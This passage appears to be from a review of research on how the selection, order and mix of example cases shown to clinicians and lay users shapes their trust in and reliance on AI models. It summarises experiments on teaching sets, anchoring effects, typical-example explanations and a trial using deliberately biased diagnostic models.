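The first group worked through nine examples chosen by the teaching method. After each answer, participants found out whether they and the model had been right. They then saw two contrasting cases and a list of typical words from similar passages, and wrote down a lesson. The second group had 18 examples chosen with LIME, nine to answer and nine just to read, with no contrasting cases or word lists. The third group had no teaching but, unlike the other two, could see the model's answer before deciding whether to use it.

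The scores in the table measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Group | All questions | Questions people answered | Questions left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, model's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Participants taught with the method scored about the same overall as those with no teaching. They were better at recognizing questions they should answer themselves, but they deferred to the model more often when it was wrong. The comparison is a fairly demanding test of the method, because even without teaching, people who can see the model's answer can sometimes tell it is wrong.

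Twenty-five of the 50 people in the teaching group wrote accurate lessons, such as that the model is good at a particular topic, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. The better selection may have helped, but so may the contrasting cases and word lists, and the study can't separate these effects. Within the teaching group, people who wrote accurate lessons scored about nine points higher than the rest. The lessons may not have caused this difference, since more careful people probably write better lessons and give better answers.

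The experiment also didn't test whether examples should suit the user. The software chose the nine examples without any information about participants' habits or errors, and each example came from a different topic. The set was closer to a sample that covers most of the topics than to one designed around what these participants would get wrong.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues corrected this in a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They first recorded how 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with and without a real model's help. Their software then searched for groups of photographs where people relied on the model too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, so new participants no longer had to work out the lesson for themselves.

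Each condition had 50 people. Those who saw the model's predictions without any teaching were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less than people working without the model. Those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time. Another group got feedback but no descriptions, on examples chosen by a rival method that looks for the model's errors, and was right 80.4% of the time. The two-point difference between the taught groups could easily be chance, and even if it is real, the descriptions might explain it rather than the choice of examples.

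The same approach had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where people scored about 75% with or without the lessons. The language model's advice in that task came with explanations and often included statements of uncertainty, so participants may already have had good warning of its mistakes.

### Matching the examples to a user's expertise

People can also differ in what they notice. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for estimating which of an image model's visual concepts a user already understands. The user labels some images, and the software gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that a copy of the model with those weights labels the images roughly as the user did. For example, a bird model might use the head and the belly, while a novice looks only at the head.

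The software then chooses images that it expects to surprise the user. For each image, it calculates

score = (user's confidence in the model's label from the image alone) − (user's confidence after also seeing the explanation)

where the explanation highlights the parts of the image that the model relied on. A high score means that the model's reasons would make its label seem less plausible to this user. Rong and colleagues base this on research in which people learned most from correcting mistakes they had been confident about.

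In a simulation with coloured shapes, one user could distinguish only colours and another only shapes. The first user learned to predict the model well from examples chosen for that user, but not from examples chosen for the second. This is good evidence that matching examples to the user matters for simulated users, though the simulation used the same kind of user model both to choose the examples and to measure the learning.

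In the experiment with people, half of the 100 participants saw 20 images chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching. They then predicted the model's labels for 15 new images. On road signs, the I-CEE group was more accurate by 11.5% (p = 0.007). On seabird species, the groups did not differ significantly overall. For the six birds that the model had mislabelled, the I-CEE group correctly predicted 46.3% of the model's labels and the other group 40.3%.

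Rong and colleagues had every participant first study only two of the four classes in each task, so that participants would think like the simulated user for whom the software had chosen the examples. They did not measure each participant's expertise. The result suggests that examples aimed at a known gap in knowledge can work better than examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching, at least for road signs. It doesn't show that software can find the gaps in a real person's knowledge. The study also had no group that saw random examples or examples meant for someone else.

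### What the software has to know about the user

Mozannar and colleagues' simulations suggest what happens when the software's assumptions about the user are wrong. The table shows how far simulated users fell short of the best possible accuracy after studying 30 examples. These users were more accurate than the model but deferred to it too often.

| Information about the user | Shortfall in accuracy |
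|---|---|
| Complete | 6.4 points |
| Habit of deferring unknown | 6.9 points |
| Pattern of errors unknown | 13.5 points |
| Both unknown, and lessons learned imprecisely | 15.1 points |
| No teaching at all | 16.7 points |

Teaching improved accuracy by about 10 points when the software had complete information, but by only about three when it had no information about where users made errors. Lacking information about users' habits reduced the improvement very little, probably because 30 examples spread over 15 topics left room for lessons that some users didn't need. That information would matter much more with only one or two examples, as in the invented scenario with 100 patients.

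The assumed error rates don't have to be exact. Mozannar and colleagues found no noticeable loss when they were wrong by as much as 0.25. A hospital could probably get estimates that accurate by having clinicians assess old cases with known outcomes, though this would use some of the time that a small teaching set is supposed to save.

However, one set of estimates may not suit every clinician. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists using a pulmonary embolism model in ordinary practice differed widely in how they responded to it, even after years of use. A teaching set designed for the average radiologist in such a department could be wrong for many of the radiologists there.

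Clinicians may also learn differently from the simulated learners. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave a model's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The experiment tested diagnosis, not learning from examples, but people who combine evidence this way could need more or clearer examples than the simulated learners do.

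Users learn some of this without a teaching set. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they had gradually found out where their software tended to go wrong, and now checked those findings more carefully. An advantage of learning this way is that radiologists learn from their own patients. But a rare type of error could take a long time to appear, and a radiologist could learn from it only after discovering that it was an error.

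### Training cases in recent studies with clinicians

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained clinicians with examples of a model's output, but usually to prepare them for a test of something else. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 experienced readers watched a ten-minute video and had access to 100 cases with the model's decision, the true result and the location of any cancers. The company that sold the model provided the training, and the cases came from a screening centre outside the study. All the readers had the same training, so the study can't show what they gained from the 100 cases or whether ten well-chosen ones would have been enough.

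*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a much more selective introduction. Before they started, nine radiologists saw five sample cases, and the model had correctly found an aneurysm in all five. The researchers chose these cases partly to build trust in the model, because they wanted to study how people respond to its false alarms. The choice was sensible for that purpose, but it would be a bad way to teach clinicians about a model, because the five cases give no sign that the model can raise false alarms.

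An earlier experiment shows how far people may follow a model after such a start. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
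|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it isn't clear how much less often, if at all, they would have followed the wrong ones without them. Still, the drop is large enough that any hospital should be wary of introducing a model with a series of its successes. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate users into relying on a model by faking its predictions during teaching. Choosing only genuine successes might have much the same effect.

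Some researchers recommend showing clinicians mistakes as well. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that radiographers and students trusted an imperfect model less after seeing its feedback, and recommends exposure to imperfect AI to reach an appropriate level of trust. But lower trust helps only if people become more doubtful about the cases the model gets wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes training simulations in which the AI's recommendations are deliberately wrong. Invented errors could keep clinicians alert, but they won't show where a particular model tends to fail.

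Another approach is to give clinicians feedback on performance. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) describes two experiments on how AI assistance and performance feedback affected radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. Radiologists could learn from such feedback that the model is more accurate overall, but they also need to know for which patients it is not.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that staff review individual failures and near misses of clinical AI. Hospitals could collect real errors for a teaching set from these reviews, which would also show whether the fault lay in the model's output, someone's interpretation of it or the design of the screen. An error caused by a confusing screen would be a poor example of what the model gets wrong. The set would also need some of the model's successes, especially on patients whom clinicians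 tend to misjudge, or it could discourage clinicians from using the model where it would help most.

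## Experiments that varied which examples people saw

Researchers can test how many successes and failures a set of examples should contain, and in what order, by showing different people different sets. Most researchers who have done this used students or people recruited online. Two recent experiments with clinicians varied the model or the form of the explanation instead, so they provide only indirect evidence about which patients to choose.

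### Clear and ambiguous cases

In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues consider an auditor who has time to look at only a few explanations. They showed 320 participants a model's explanations for either clear or ambiguous examples. An example was clear if human raters agreed on its correct label and ambiguous otherwise. One dataset was a table of records, like most patient data, and the other contained images. The abstract doesn't mention clinicians.

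Clear examples raised trust as long as the explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, clear examples helped people notice the problem, which lowered trust. Leemann and colleagues describe the effect of ambiguity as potentially substantial, but it differed between the table and the images, so its size in a clinical model is hard to guess.

A likely reason is that people who know the right answer also know roughly what the reasons for it should be. If a patient has a fever, very low blood pressure and bacteria in the blood, a doctor expects the explanation for a high sepsis risk to include blood pressure and would be surprised to see an ID number. If doctors can't agree whether a patient has sepsis, they could defend almost any list of reasons.

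An evaluator looking for gross faults should therefore include some clear cases. But clear cases with sensible explanations can also make a mediocre model look good, because they are often easy for both doctors and models. The pairs of extreme patients in research papers may well have this effect, although patients with extreme predicted risks aren't always clear cases. Doctors could disagree about a patient to whom the model gives a risk of 98%.

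### Successes first or failures first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of example order in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They recruited 110 university students rather than clinicians. The students used a tool that searches cooking videos for actions and objects, and had to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool's model recognized well, and four involved things it recognized badly. About half the students saw the model's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first.

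Students who saw the model's strengths first got more of the rules wrong than those who saw its weaknesses first, by roughly half a standard deviation, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the model's accuracy on the things it recognized well. The order made no detectable difference to students' estimates of its accuracy on the things it recognized badly.

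Explanations didn't remove these effects. Students who saw explanations were more confident in their predictions of the model's output for new video frames, but they were no more accurate than students who saw none. Both groups were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Early impressions may not account for the whole difference in mistakes. Students who started with the strengths reached the harder rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry.

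In a hospital, the method used to select patients can easily determine their order without anyone intending it. A display of prototypes and criticisms would naturally start with the prototypes. If the model is usually right about typical patients, clinicians would first see a run of successes and might then trust it too much with unusual patients. Clinicians who started with a review of the model's errors might instead ignore it even where it is reliable. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an introduction that focuses on the model's strengths and includes an occasional error, with an explanation of why it happened.

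An earlier experiment suggests that the order in which people see a model's correct and wrong answers matters more to those who know the subject. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals to 55 people who had studied entomology for at least a year and 56 novices. A simulated model had labelled 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

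The order affected only the trained participants' trust. Those who saw the errors first had low trust that barely recovered, although the model then labelled 19 photographs in a row correctly. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. The novices overestimated the model's accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't recognize many of its mistakes.

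Clinicians, like the trained participants, can recognize many errors, so seeing errors early could make them distrust a useful model. But no sensible introduction would begin with 21 errors in a row, and distrust was a reasonable response to a model that was wrong more than half the time. A wrong risk estimate is also harder to recognize than a mislabelled butterfly, because one patient's outcome can't show whether the estimate was right.

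Two larger experiments, reported in Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues' *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), found much weaker effects. The 713 participants, recruited online, looked at blurred photographs in which a box supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photographs, and the model was right on 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third.

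Participants' final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face on average in all three groups, and the groups' trust ratings were almost identical. Order had a clear effect only when the model misplaced its box in a difficult photograph. In those cases, participants' final boxes overlapped the model's by 19% if most of its errors had come early, and by 24% if most had come late. Early errors therefore made people slightly less willing to follow a wrong suggestion.

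| Task | Participants | Orders compared | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen rules | 110 students | Strengths or weaknesses first | More mistakes after strengths; strengths underrated after weaknesses |
| Insects | 55 trained, 56 novices | All correct or all wrong labels first | Lower trust after errors, in trained people only |
| Blurred faces | 359 online participants | Accuracy of 80% then 40%, or the reverse | Slightly less agreement with wrong boxes after early errors |

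The smaller effect in the last experiment makes sense because the errors were less concentrated and most people could find the face themselves, so they had little need to form an opinion of the model. Order probably matters most when errors come in long runs and users can't easily check the model's answers. Many risk predictions are hard to check at the time, so anyone who introduces a clinical model should probably mix its successes and errors, which takes no extra work.

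In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told that the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after an update. If clinicians do the same, a hospital that announces a minor update could lose some of the benefit of earlier training.

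### How many failures to include

Anyone who shows errors alongside successes also has to decide how many errors to include. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes an experiment in which 165 people judged a model's readings of handwritten digits, and the share of errors they saw varied from 3% to 60%. Trust was much lower at 30% than at 3%, but differed little between 30% and 60%.

The task was not clinical, but the result suggests that a few errors in a small set could have a large effect on clinicians' trust. Three errors among ten patients might lower it almost as much as six would. If the model is wrong about only one patient in 30, either set would make it look much less accurate than it is.

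An obvious remedy is to tell people how accurate the model is overall. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this in an experiment with 418 lay people in the UK, who assessed a model's predictions of whether skin lesions were cancerous. Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were closest on average to its accuracy on the 15 cases they then saw, not to the overall figure they had been told, although the researchers warn that the match could be a coincidence.

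The experiment also varied the examples in the introduction. One group saw two very confident predictions, another saw two very unconfident ones, and a third saw one of each. A fourth saw one of each and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot. The last group saw no examples.

It made no difference whether the model was confident or unconfident about the examples. The clearest difference was between the group that saw the altered photographs and the group that saw no examples, and it appeared on only some of the measures. Warning people about a specific weakness may therefore have more effect than choosing between good and bad examples.

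However, the test of good and bad examples was weak. An unconfident prediction isn't necessarily wrong, so the experiment didn't compare successes with errors. Participants could also click through practice predictions before they started, and typically did so 13 times, which may have masked the effect of two examples.

Ventura and colleagues used five sets of 15 cases and conclude that the set people assessed mattered more than the introduction. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%.

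Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because the gap between trust and accuracy depends on the cases even if people ignore them. Suppose everyone rates their trust in the model at 70 out of 100. If the model was right about 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the gap is 0 for the first set and 20 for the second, even though the cases didn't affect anyone's rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4%. The cases people saw probably mattered about as much as the introduction, and neither mattered very much.

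### Typical examples instead of close matches

The best evidence that the choice of examples can help people detect errors comes from *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025). In this study, 98 lay people judged a model's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script chosen to be unfamiliar to them. Each person saw 36 digits, half of which the model had misclassified. Each digit appeared beside three training images of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the training images that most closely matched the new image, while the other saw images typical of the predicted digit.

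To find typical images, the software first uses LIME on 1,000 training images of each digit to find the regions that matter, and keeps those that affect the model's confidence across the whole class. It also makes a standard version of the digit by taking the median value of every pixel. It then calculates a score for each training image of that digit:

score = the sum, over all the important regions, of the squared differences between the image and the standard version

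The explanation consists of the three images with the lowest scores. As written, the formula uses the new image only to decide which digit to look up. Unless the software first narrows the candidates to close matches, every image the model classifies as a 4 gets the same three examples. These examples are closer to prototypes than to the neighbours in the method's name.

| | Closest matches | Typical examples |
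|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's wrong readings (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of its correct readings | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgments | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The improvement of five percentage points is modest, about two more digits out of 36, but people did not lose confidence in the model's correct readings. Yang and colleagues' heat maps, by contrast, made people doubt correct answers too. Typical examples would help less with a more accurate model because there would be fewer errors to catch, but they shouldn't make people's judgments worse.

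Close matches can hide an error. When the software mislabels an image as a 4, it searches the 4s for those most like the image, which make the error look reasonable. A typical 4 makes it easier to see that the image isn't a 4. Similarly, suppose a model wrongly predicts sepsis for a patient whose heart is racing because of bleeding. The closest matches among past sepsis patients might be the few who also had little more than a racing heart. Typical sepsis patients, with fever and high lactate, would show how poorly this patient fits the diagnosis.

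The same display could do harm when an unusual patient has sepsis, because that patient wouldn't look like the typical ones either, and a clinician might dismiss a correct alert. Patients with the same disease can also differ much more than handwritten versions of the same digit, which share one basic shape. The method would need testing on a disease with several common forms before anyone relied on it. It also chooses which past cases to show, not which patients to explain.

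The group that saw typical examples didn't find them more helpful than the other group found theirs, and didn't trust the model more. Each person saw only one kind, so they had nothing to compare it with. Yang and colleagues instead asked 37 people to choose between helpful and random examples of a category, and another 37 to choose between helpful and misleading ones. People tended to prefer the helpful examples, especially when the categories were unfamiliar. A hospital that asks clinicians whether a set of patients was useful may therefore learn little unless it also shows them another set.

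Choosing which examples people see can help them learn a rule as well as catch errors. Håvardstun et al. (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching*, found that people identified simple logical rules more successfully from examples chosen to teach those rules than from random ones, though clinical models rarely follow rules that simple.

### Clinicians who could see the flaw

Choosing revealing patients is useful only if clinicians recognize what those cases show about the model. A trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* gives reason to doubt that they always will. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were given a model's ratings to help them decide whether real patients' respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia,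 heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and others were biased on purpose. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

| Help from the model | Change from unaided accuracy of about 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
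| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The heat maps did not undo the harm, even though they showed the problem. For one patient without pneumonia, the map highlighted features related to age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

In the husky experiment, nearly all the students noticed the snow, but they had studied machine learning and the researchers asked them directly how the model worked. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and the problem with their model was harder to infer from the picture. Snow is easy to recognize, but a clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to think of bone density, then of age, and then of the possibility that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia.

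The trial didn't vary which patients clinicians saw, so it can't rule out that a better selection would have helped. A heat map of one patient shows which areas of the image influenced the model's prediction, but not that the same areas influence its predictions for everyone over 80. Showing clinicians two patients with similar lungs, one aged 60 and the other 85, might have made the bias much easier to see. SP-LIME's selection method does little to favor such a pair.

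A written explanation might not have been enough either. "Age over 80 raises the risk" sounds reasonable because older people do get pneumonia more often, and unlike the asthma effect, it doesn't contradict anything doctors know. The fault is in how much the model relies on age. Evaluators can't assume clinicians will catch a plausible fault just because one of the chosen patients shows it.

### Explanations of skin disease predictions

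Orson Xu and colleagues compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists the four displays they tested. One showed only the model's prediction and its confidence. The others added similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation written by a large language model.

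The written explanations made lay people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that they improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the model was correct, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone.

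If these figures are percentage points, written explanations would help lay people overall only if the model was right more than about 61% of the time.

Physicians improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they do best without explanations. With explanations, physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the persuasive effect falls sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

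The lay experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily a few examples would persuade clinicians to trust a model. But Jabbour and colleagues' trial shows that clinicians can still rely heavily on a bad model. Xu and colleagues varied the type of explanation, not the choice of patients, and the display of similar images was not a test of different ways to choose them.

### What a test with clinicians would have to vary

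A direct test would give groups of clinicians the same model, the same type of explanation and the same number of patients, and vary only how the patients are chosen. One group might see ten patients with typical attributions, another the ten with the highest predicted risks, a third ten chosen to cover the model's features, and a fourth ten chosen at random.

The main difficulty is that the selections would also contain different numbers of errors. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients described earlier, the model is wrong about 90, so ten random patients would include about one error, while ten random flagged patients would include seven. If clinicians who saw flagged patients then trusted the model less, the cause could be the number of errors rather than the patients' risk. The researchers could run the comparison twice, once with the number of errors each selection naturally contains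 and once with the same number in every group.

They would also need several sets of patients for each rule. If every clinician in the high-risk group saw the same ten patients, one memorable case could determine the result. The order should be random for each clinician, since a list that starts with the worst errors could leave a different impression from one that ends with them.

Trust ratings would be a poor way to judge the outcome. Ford and Keane's participants became better at spotting errors without any change in trust, and Pesenti and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour slightly without changing their ratings. It would be better to ask clinicians to predict the model's output for new patients, in the proportions they would see on the ward. Missed patients are so rare that they would need a separate test. The researchers could also plant a fault like the asthma effect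 and count how many clinicians find it. Some clinicians should look for faults while others treat patients, because a selection of examples that works for the first task may fail for the second.

Such a trial is feasible if the effect is large. If 50% of clinicians find the planted fault with one selection of patients and 70% with another, researchers would need about 90 clinicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need about 360 clinicians, fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take almost 400 per group.
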